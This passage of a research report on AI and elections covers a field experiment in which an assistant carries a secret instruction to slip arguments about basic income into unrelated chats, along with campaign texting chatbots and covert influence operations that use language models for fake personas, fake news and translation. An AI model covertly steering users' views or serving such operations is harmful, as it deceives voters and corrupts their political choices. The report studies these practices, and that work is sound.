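where p is the turnout rate and d is the effect, both as fractions. If half of the people would vote anyway, detecting Mann's 1.8 points takes about 12,000 people in each group, and detecting the 0.25 points from text messages takes 640,000. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people through state voter files, so in principle they could look up who voted. With half of those people in each group, they would be likely to notice only an effect of about 5 points, nearly three times what Resistbot achieved.

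## Will voters have the conversation at all?

Most voters rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, and a chatbot that raises the subject uninvited seems to change few minds. In a 2026 field experiment, eight weeks of political arguments inserted into everyday conversations had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. But some voters do ask chatbots about elections, and they are most likely to want help deciding how to vote in lower-profile races.

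The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused on how persuasive messages are and neglected how many people see them. A message's overall effect is its persuasiveness multiplied by its audience size, but according to the essay, audience size varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has more effect than a highly persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

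Chatbots fit this pattern. The most persuasive combination that Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain moved people 15.9 points, only 1.7 times as far as the 9.4 points for an average conversation. The Okafor group could probably increase its number of conversations by a much larger factor by getting its link onto the local paper's home page, though it might have to pay for the space.

Multiplying audience by persuasiveness treats a passing sentence and a nine-minute conversation as equal exposure, though they may have very different effects.

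The companies that run popular assistants already reach voters whom a campaign would have to pay to reach. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The insertions were so clumsy that they made the news. A company that wanted to influence an election could try stealth persuasion, a subtler method in which the assistant works arguments into conversations about other things only where they fit.

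### An experiment in stealth persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and image generation. In June and July 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, offering to pay people who used it. Even with the offer of payment, only 4,423 enrolled, or fewer than one in 1,000, though many people probably never opened the email.

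For the first four weeks, the assistant did not try to change participants' minds about the policy under study. Participants did weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so they would get used to it. Those who already used another assistant could import a file of their preferences. Average trust in the new assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

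The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one openly persuasive chat about basic income.

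The secret instruction told the assistant to argue against the participant's existing view of basic income. It could bring the policy up at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the person was already discussing something like jobs, money or automation. Before the participant saw a reply, a second model checked any mention of the policy and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

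Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, which should make persuasion easier. It also comes up naturally in conversations about everyday money problems, and AI companies have an interest in it as a response to job losses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied the effects of basic income.

During the eight weeks, participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved people towards the side the assistant argued for, with margins of error in brackets. For the last row, the researchers counted support for payments of $1,500 a month as a "yes" vote and every other answer as a "no".

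| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitudes, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| "Yes" or "no" to $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Comparisons between survey experiments and real campaigns usually involve different people, issues and questions. Here all three were the same, so the tenfold gap must come from how the persuasion took place.

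The stealth effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It passed a preregistered one-sided test, which counts only movement in the expected direction, but the ordinary margin of error touches zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

### Why the stealth arguments did so little

One explanation is that people seldom heard them. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, or roughly two per person over eight weeks. The researchers had expected to reach nearly everyone, but after five weeks they had reached only a third of the group. They then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The share rose to 60%, but the rest never encountered the subject.

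The assistant also missed most of its opportunities to mention basic income. A classifier identified about 18 conversations per participant in which something the person wrote might have led the assistant to bring it up, but the assistant did so in only 11% of them. Many of those opportunities may have been poor. Still, the low exposure seems partly due to the cautious instruction as well as to what people talked about.

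The other explanation is that the mentions were weak. In a typical stealth conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, while the assistant wrote 212 words in the overt chat. Arguments against the policy often began by acknowledging its benefits.

To separate the two explanations, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who actually heard an argument. They couldn't simply compare those people with everybody else, because people who often discuss money and jobs with a chatbot may differ in other ways. They used the random assignment instead. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who heard such an argument, then

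effect on people reached = effect on the whole group ÷ extra share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

If low exposure were the only reason the stealth effect was small, this figure would be close to the 0.36 for the overt conversation. It is about a fifth of that, so reaching everyone would only have doubled the stealth effect.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the chat, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read their two sentences weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. The tenfold gap then splits roughly into a factor of two for people the assistant didn't reach, another two for fading, and two and a half for the weakness of the mentions. The breakdown is rough because the 0.14 could be anything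 from about 0.04 to 0.24, and because people's own behaviour decided who was in that group.

More frequent mentions did not visibly increase persuasion. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The experiment could have missed a real effect, though. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the two groups should have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

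The cause doesn't seem to be a poor model or prompt. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, an openly persuasive chat about basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The researchers had also run a pilot during the first four weeks. They told the assistant to emphasise the mental health benefits of social media to some participants and to give others a balanced account, then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. The assistant hid its aim, as it did later with basic income, but this time the topic was certain to come up. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the later stealth effect. The difference was still 0.10 three weeks later, but by the ninth week it was too small to distinguish from chance. Hidden persuasion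 can therefore work when people are already discussing the subject.

### What the users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each). The overt chat was far more obvious, and participants rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than a chat about autumn for trying to persuade them.

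Velez and colleagues conclude that stealth persuasion could lead a company to lose users. They base this mostly on what people said they would do. The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. But participants lost money if they stopped using it, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary customers would have left.

A company that wanted a bigger effect could raise politics more often or argue at greater length, but both would make the persuasion easier to notice. The researchers used a reward model, which predicts user preferences, to score replies to 437 real opening messages. The stealth reply scored higher than an overtly persuasive one in 67% of cases.

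### Would a more determined company do better?

In some ways the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. Attitudes to basic income are unusually easy to change, and both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas like it. Opinions about a presidential candidate would be harder to change. The researchers also paid people to keep talking to the assistant and then steered them towards the economy. On the same platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so an assistant with an instruction about either would have had very few chances to act on it.

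In other ways the experiment may understate what a company could do. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers changed only the system prompt. A company could also train the model to persuade, or have it draw on slanted sources. It could spread a left-wing or right-wing slant across many subjects, which would create more chances to influence users but also leave more evidence for outside testers. People who have relied on an assistant for years might trust it more than participants trusted theirs after a month. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

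It's also unclear how long either effect would have lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the end, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

The exposure argument implies that even a tiny effect could matter if a company's assistant reaches enough voters. If 10 million voters used an assistant that shifted 1 in 100 of them, it would move 100,000 votes. A campaign chatbot with a 21-point effect would need about 480,000 conversations to do the same. For a presidential race, 1 in 100 is probably much too high, since Lin and colleagues' overt chatbots shifted stated votes by only about 2 percentage points in the United States. An assistant with a tenth of that effect would shift 20,000 votes out of 10 million. This could still decide a very close election, but no experiment has shown that stealth persuasion moves votes for a candidate.

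### When voters ask the questions

A voter who asks an assistant about an election gives it the opening that the basic income assistant usually lacked. Such questions are rare for most of the year. Anthropic found that 0.51% of US Claude conversations in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and another 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in some way. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000.

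These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who had at least one such conversation is much higher. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) concerned the midterms. With 3,160 participants, that is almost one midterm conversation for every two people, though some presumably had several and most had none.

People talk to Claude about politics more as an election approaches. In Anthropic's published figures for April and May 2026, politics accounted for about half a percent of US conversations, similar to home furnishing. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of those figures by the newsletter Free Systems, compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Anthropic reported that about 10% of US conversations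 touched on politics on Election Day in November, and that the share about elections or voting was roughly ten times its September level.

Surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of voters use chatbots this way, though many dislike the idea:

- Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. About four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news.
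- In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in April, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Some 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate in the midterms.
- *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll by Change Research, in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to say so.

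Many more voters see AI-written answers without starting a conversation, because Google puts AI summaries above its search results. In polling quoted by Higher Ground Labs (2026), an investor in campaign technology, 62% of voters said they would use Google search. A short summary is more like a leaflet than the conversations in the experiments, so we can't infer much about the effect of summaries from those results.

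Most people who do ask a chatbot about politics want information. In the spring data, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But some voters ask for advice. A New York Times report reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter named Taylor who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of the mayoral election. Claude linked to voter guides, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city councillor, Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman advanced to the final round, and Pratt was eliminated.

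There is no sign that anyone instructed Claude to favour Bass. It was answering a tactical question from a voter who already knew which result she wanted to prevent. Still, Claude recommended a candidate by name in a real election, to a voter who had chosen to consult it. A company that secretly preferred one candidate could have its assistant recommend that candidate to everyone who asked a similar question.

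### How good the answers are

Assistants can also mislead voters when no one is trying to persuade them. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI answered common questions about voting. When it released the report, the center said the answers were often incomplete or inconsistent and directed people to the state's official election website less than half the time. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a bad answer can lose the chance to vote, whichever candidate they prefer.

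Chatbots' answers about candidates can be out of date. Higher Ground Labs held a meeting about California's June primary with people who had tracked what chatbots told voters there. The leading models generally listed all 61 candidates for governor correctly. They picked up breaking news within hours when they searched the web, but when they relied on their training data, some discussed a prominent candidate's 2020 presidential campaign without mentioning that the candidate was now running for governor.

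Derek Johnson, in CyberScoop, quotes an outside expert, Linzer, who warns of ideological bias and of answers that draw on users' earlier chats to flatter them. An assistant that mostly confirms what someone already believes is unlikely to change their vote, but it may make them more certain of it.

Campaigns can influence these answers without controlling the model, because an assistant that searches the web depends on what it finds. In California, chatbots often cited local non-profit newsrooms, Facebook posts and the state's official page of candidate statements. Only one of the four tracked candidates for governor had submitted a statement to that page. Higher Ground Labs has a commercial reason to tell campaigns to work on this, and it offers no evidence that better sources changed anyone's vote.

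It is unclear how persuadable the voters who ask chatbots are. Velez and colleagues expect them to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. But they may be easier to persuade in less prominent contests. In Anthropic's data on the midterms, Claude's users asked for help deciding how to vote far more often in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Even people who follow politics closely often know little about judicial races and ballot measures, and both ordinary campaigning and chatbots have moved opinion the most on ballot measures.

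Dana's council election is similar. She might never tap the Okafor group's link, but she could easily ask the assistant on her phone which candidate is better on night buses. The answer would depend on the company that runs the assistant and on what the local paper has published about Reed's vote.

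## How do campaigns use AI to talk with voters, and what does a changed vote cost?

In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters. Roughly one in 100 people who get such a text talk with the chatbot, so most of the money goes to finding willing people and very little to the AI. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race decided by about 305,000 votes, a chatbot that supported the winner may have gained her a few hundred votes, at somewhere between $160 and $550 each.

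### From approved material to a conversation

Ace Parsi, a Democrat, used AI chatbots to text voters in his campaign against the Republican congressman Riley Moore in West Virginia. He did so even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't support. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Parsi said using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of the campaign, and that he saw them as another way to make people feel listened to.

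Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how clients of Convos, a company that runs campaign chatbots, begin by supplying the candidate's biography, policies and events. Convos calls the next step training. The software probably finds relevant passages in the approved material and has a language model turn them into a reply, rather than retraining a model. Tom Carroll, the company's chief executive, has said Convos differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's data. That restricts what the chatbot can talk about, but it still needs software to write its replies, and CBS News describes campaign chatbots in general as running on language models.

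The campaign also tells the chatbot how to engage voters. Convos recommends that its clients' bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. OpenAI's rules forbid campaign messaging on this scale, so a vendor that follows them has to use another company's model or an open-weight one.

A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once somebody replies, according to the Republican strategist Eric Wilson in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). Carroll says the bot answers within 30 seconds in any language. Convos encourages campaigns to say in the first text that an AI is involved, which a few states require. Its co-founder Andrew Missey says some people talk longer when they know an AI is involved, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

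Finally, the campaign keeps the answers. Convos tells its clients which questions, worries and frustrations come up most, and campaigns use this to write later messages. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting company, told Javaid that campaigns had never listened to voters at such a scale. But the people who reply are an odd sample. If one person in 100 replies, the other 99 may care about something else. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could well be a better guide to what voters care about.

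### How many people reply

Santalucia said Vector had sent 2.5 million texts by July 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 for every 100 texts. He also said that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those who do go on to exchange ten or more texts. The response rate is several times the conversation rate, but the figures are consistent if Vector counts only longer exchanges as conversations. Many of the other replies may be no more than "stop" or "who is this?"

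A texting campaign in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court race produced similar numbers. Chris Taylor, a liberal appeals court judge, ran against a conservative colleague, Maria Lazar. Defend Our Courts, an outside group supporting Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message read, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". The group reported that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News gives much the same figures and says the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

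More exact figures have circulated second-hand: 1,172,587 people texted, 21,316 conversations and about $84,000 spent. The number of people texted agrees with what Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio. The number of conversations is about twice the "over 10,000" responses the group mentioned, though the two figures don't strictly conflict. The group gave the station no figure for cost. The share of people texted who had a conversation was 1.8% by the second-hand account and about 0.9% by the group's own.

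### Does it work outside a survey?

Participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to finish the conversation, but a voter who gets a text can stop replying at any point. This makes the persuasive effect smaller and harder to measure.

Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, used a social media chatbot to try to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The chatbot attempted deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens first. It detected the topic of each message and sent back a suitable piece of information or personal story prepared by the researchers, rather than composing its own reply. The researchers based this material on scripts from an earlier door-to-door study.

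The estimated effects were positive after statistical adjustment, but people had dropped out of the experimental groups at different rates. If people who dislike the subject leave a conversation about it, those who remain will look more sympathetic even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore calculated the range of possible effects under different assumptions about the people who left, and that range included zero.

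Researchers have also tested deep canvassing with a language model. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, 1,108 American adults talked with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, measured immediately afterwards. That is a third of the effect of one openly persuasive chat about basic income, though prejudice is probably harder to change.

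Offer-Westort and colleagues argue that a chatbot with a fraction of a canvasser's effect could still be worth using if it reached far more people at lower cost. That depends on how much it costs to start a conversation.

### What a conversation costs

The most detailed estimate comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who ran two survey experiments with more than 10,400 people and then bought some conversations at market prices. In the first experiment, an immigration chatbot did no better than a three-minute video. The second compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements won over nearly the same share of people, though the advertisements did better by 0.059 points on the five-point scale.

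To measure the cost of getting people to chat with an AI, the researchers spent $199.74 on an ad through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Each conversation therefore cost $3.68 in total, of which the model was little more than 1%. The researchers also tried paying people a dollar to chat, and calculated the cost of recruiting on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

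To estimate votes from conversations, they assumed that 5 in every 100 conversations would produce a lasting change, matching the immigration chatbot's effect after about a month.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

They estimated $100 for a video advertisement, the usual method. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises the published version of the study, which has almost the same results, with a top figure of $75 for chatbots.

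So chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison leans heavily in their favour. People in a survey have to watch the video, whereas people on YouTube can look away, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the 1%, which turned a lasting effect of 5 percentage points into 0.05. They also used the price that campaign professionals gave for YouTube advertising, $50 per 1,000 views, although Google's own data put it between $2.70 and $8.10:

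cost per person persuaded = $0.05 per view ÷ 0.0005 persuaded per view = $100

With the experts' median of 14%, the same calculation gives about $7. The chatbot's effect was not reduced. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since someone who types a reply has at least read the message. But the transcripts showed the researchers that people recruited on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited on Meta, so some reduction seems necessary. The researchers acknowledge both problems. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, each person persuaded would cost roughly $340 to $530.

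The 5 points are a change in opinion about college tuition for immigrants, which the study counts as votes. If conversations had the effects on vote choice that Lin and colleagues measured, and a third of the effect lasted, they would cost between about $100 and $520 per vote at these prices.

Whichever figures are right, Chen and colleagues thought scale was the larger obstacle. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. If a campaign talked with all of them, it would persuade about 5,500, about 110 of whom would live in a state with 2% of the population.

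Meta has far more users, but few of them want to talk. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages, close to the response rate in Wisconsin. A campaign would have to show the ad to 130 million American adults to get 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. A video persuades some viewers without needing a reply. Even after the researchers cut its effect to 1%, a video gained about 5 votes per 10,000 viewers, compared with 4.4 per 10,000 people shown the invitation to chat. A campaign can also reach an estimated 42 million viewers a month on YouTube, but it can't buy that many conversations anywhere.

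A real campaign might get a worse response, because a university ran these ads and people tend to trust universities more than political groups. The response would also worsen as a campaign expanded, because the most willing people would respond first.

In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots had about one and a half times the immediate effect of a short video on immigration. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per person persuaded would fall from $48–$74 to about $32–$49. But a more persuasive model doesn't make people more likely to answer the first message.

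### What the Wisconsin texts may have bought

The second-hand Wisconsin figures allow a rough calculation for a real election:

votes gained = people contacted × share who converse × effect on vote choice × share that lasts

The table uses two of Lin and colleagues' results for the effect on vote choice, a gain of 2.13 percentage points for Harris and a gain of 7.20 points for Poilievre.

| Input | Low case | High case |
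|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,172,587 | 1,172,587 |
| Share who converse | 1.82% | 1.82% |
| Effect on vote choice | 2.13 points | 7.20 points |
| Share that lasts | One third | One third |
| **Votes gained** | **About 150** | **About 510** |
| **Cost per vote, if the total was $84,000** | **About $550** | **About $160** |

Each conversation cost $3.94, slightly more than one from the unpaid Meta ad. If the chatbot had produced the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, each vote would have cost about $79. The Wisconsin estimate is higher almost entirely because it assumes that changing a vote is harder than changing an opinion about tuition.

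The calculation makes several assumptions that could be wrong:

- The 21,316 conversations took place. With 10,000, the range falls to about 70 to 240 votes, at $350 to $1,180 each.
- A text exchange persuades as well as an eight-minute chat in a paid survey. It probably doesn't, because a chatbot that writes a sentence or two at a time has less room for the facts that seem to do much of the persuading.
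- The people who replied were as persuadable as the survey participants, and the effects carry over from contests for national office to one for a court.
- People voted the way they would have told a researcher they would vote.
- A third of the effect lasted until election day. That share comes from candidate ratings about 41 days after the conversation, and Wisconsin voters had less than three weeks in which to forget.
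- The $84,000 covers the whole cost, including staff.
- The text had no effect on anyone who didn't reply.

Some of these errors would make the estimate too low. If the whole effect had lasted, the gain would have been about 450 to 1,500 votes, at $55 to $185 each. The chatbot also targeted supposedly undecided voters in a low-profile race, who may be easier to persuade. But if only 10–20% of the people who replied had a conversation of any length, as Santalucia's figures suggest, and the rest were unaffected, the gain would have been 15 to 100 votes.

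None of these estimates comes close to the winning margin. With 99% of precincts counted, Taylor led Lazar by about 305,000 votes (905,157 to 600,044), according to Heartland Signal's *Chris Taylor wins Wisconsin Supreme Court election, defeating conservative Maria Lazar*. Even if all 510 votes in the high case had switched from Lazar to Taylor, each changing the margin by two, they would account for about 0.3% of the lead. If every voter had talked with the chatbot, the high case would have shifted the margin by only about 72,000 votes.

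Taylor's lead of about 20 percentage points was unusually large. The liberal candidate won by about 10 points the year before (Pirlot, 2026, *Victory margins in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade*). But even a close race would be hard to change with AI conversations. Suppose a candidate trails by 6,000 votes and needs 3,000 people to switch. In the high case, that takes 125,000 conversations. At Wisconsin's response rate, the campaign would have to text almost 7 million people, more than the state's population.

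### The response rate matters most

Some inputs in the formula can grow much more than others. Defend Our Courts had already texted more than three-quarters as many people as voted, so it couldn't have contacted many more. The share of the effect that lasts can at most triple, from a third to all of it. A better chatbot might double or triple the effect on vote choice. But more than 98% of the people who got a text never had a conversation, and if a campaign got even one in ten of them to have one, it would gain more than five times as many votes.

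The many people who don't reply also matter. In the high case, the campaign would lose as many votes as the chatbot gained if the text annoyed one in every 2,250 of them into switching sides. This is plausible. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who sometimes gets five political texts a day, told Javaid that they make her "super, super annoyed". Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion ignores whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

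The text might also have helped Taylor by reminding people to vote. In the large 2018 experiment with Vote.org, ordinary texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. The same effect on 1,172,587 people would bring out about 2,900 extra voters. If they split 60–40 for Taylor, like the rest of the state, her margin would grow by nearly 600 votes. By the table's estimates, the conversations moved it by about 300 to 1,000. A plain reminder without AI might therefore have done about as much as the chatbot, and one sent only to her supporters might have done more.

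### When both sides do it

If Lazar's supporters had run an equally persuasive chatbot and held just as many conversations, the effects would roughly have cancelled out, and each group would have spent $84,000 for almost no net gain in votes. If they had held 10,000 conversations against Taylor's 21,316, Taylor's net gain in the high case would have been about 270 votes instead of 510. Neither side could safely stop, because the other would then get the full advantage.

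People in the industry say that Republicans are adopting AI faster than Democrats, although Parsi is a Democrat and Defend Our Courts is aligned with the Democratic Party. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports a survey in which 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily in their work, compared with 49% of Democratic ones. The survey covers all uses of AI, including writing and data analysis, so it doesn't show which party uses AI to talk to more voters. One Republican operative expected AI agents to start phoning voters to persuade them. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini.

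Any advantage from starting first may not last long. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and every new client adds to the texts that voters already ignore. Jessica Alter, whose group Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, says political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and she doubts AI will make it work again when people already hate it. If both sides in the council race hired a texting company, Dana would get messages from both Okafor's and Reed's chatbots, and she might well delete them.

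## How do covert influence operations use language models?

Covert influence operations use language models mostly for routine work, such as drafting posts, translating, keeping fake people in character and writing progress reports for the client. Models let small teams produce much more, but most operations that companies have exposed since 2025 seem to have reached few real people. False stories can also reach voters when a chatbot finds them online and repeats them. This happened to a Texas Senate candidate two weeks before the 2026 midterms.

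Much of the evidence comes from threat reports that AI companies publish after banning an operation's accounts. The company can read exactly what the operators asked for, which investigators of earlier campaigns rarely could, but it sees only the work that went through its own model.

### What the models do

In Bangladesh's Gaibandha District, one person used a custom program to generate fake news in batches with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, all favouring the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The stories were for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

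Other operations had the model rewrite existing material. A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse took real Malaysian reporting, had Claude reword it several times and published it under invented names. It also ran articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without saying where they came from. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had Claude do a sub-editor's job in an existing newsroom, turning local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles.

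Translation helps operators reach more people and hide their origins. Three Iranian operations used Claude in six languages and planned to expand to 20. The Russian operators behind a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written their English posts. OpenAI says its models didn't write the institute's website, where one article hinted at a Russian author by calling Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

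Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the most elaborate use of fake people, a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had its own political leaning, which Claude kept consistent from post to post. When a real user posted something, Claude also chose whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, depending on what the client wanted. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but couldn't confirm that a state was paying.

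Models also help operators choose targets. The company behind Malaysia Pulse sold a platform that used census data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, looking for tensions over race, religion and royalty. Researchers at Vanderbilt University reported in 2025 that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The company's internal documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and a system for giving fake accounts material tailored to individual people. GoLaxy denied running such a system, and internal documents can exaggerate what a product does.

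Covert influence operations use language models for a surprising amount of office administration. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, who used ChatGPT to polish their work reports. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

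Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that influence groups used its Gemini model for research, personas and translation, and that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of this use. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. Neither figure measures how many people saw the results.

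### How many people saw the results

OpenAI and Anthropic often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (material stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts) to Category Six. It measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

| Operation | What the model did | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial persona service (Anthropic, 2025) | Wrote for over 100 fake accounts and chose their actions | Engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
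| Two Chinese operations posing as Americans or criticising US policy (OpenAI, 2026) | Wrote comments and made cartoons | Little or no engagement with most posts; Category One |
| International Burke Institute, Russia (OpenAI, 2026) | Wrote posts and replies to Substack users | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each; low Category Three |
| Malaysian election platform (Anthropic, 2026) | Built profiles and fake dossiers, rewrote news, helped run about 1,000 accounts | No sign of spread to real communities; Category Two |
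| Russian state-media desks (Anthropic, 2026) | Wrote articles, captions and scripts | About 2,000 views for one matched Telegram post; other text aired on television or radio |
| Bangladeshi fake news (Anthropic, 2026) | Invented headlines and stories | Videos on several channels, but no evidence of a wider audience; Category Three |

Some of these figures are weak evidence of how many people the operations reached. The commercial service "engaged with" tens of thousands of accounts, but that may mean only that its fake people liked or answered their posts. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views for one government official. However, the platform also generated artificial views on request, so some of the audience that a client paid for may not have existed. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

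The ratings aren't fully comparable either. OpenAI put the Burke Institute in Category Three because of some signs that it had reached real audiences. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation the same rating but reported no evidence that it had spread beyond a set of channels.

The Russian state-media desks had an advantage over the others because Sputnik and RIA Novosti already have followers and their staff only needed to produce content. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

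### More propaganda, about as persuasive

Two studies suggest why operators would adopt a model even if it doesn't bring them new readers. In the earlier one, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from real covert campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write its own versions. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. GPT-3's versions therefore had about 83% of the original propaganda's effect, and they were more persuasive when a person edited the model's instructions or discarded its weaker articles.

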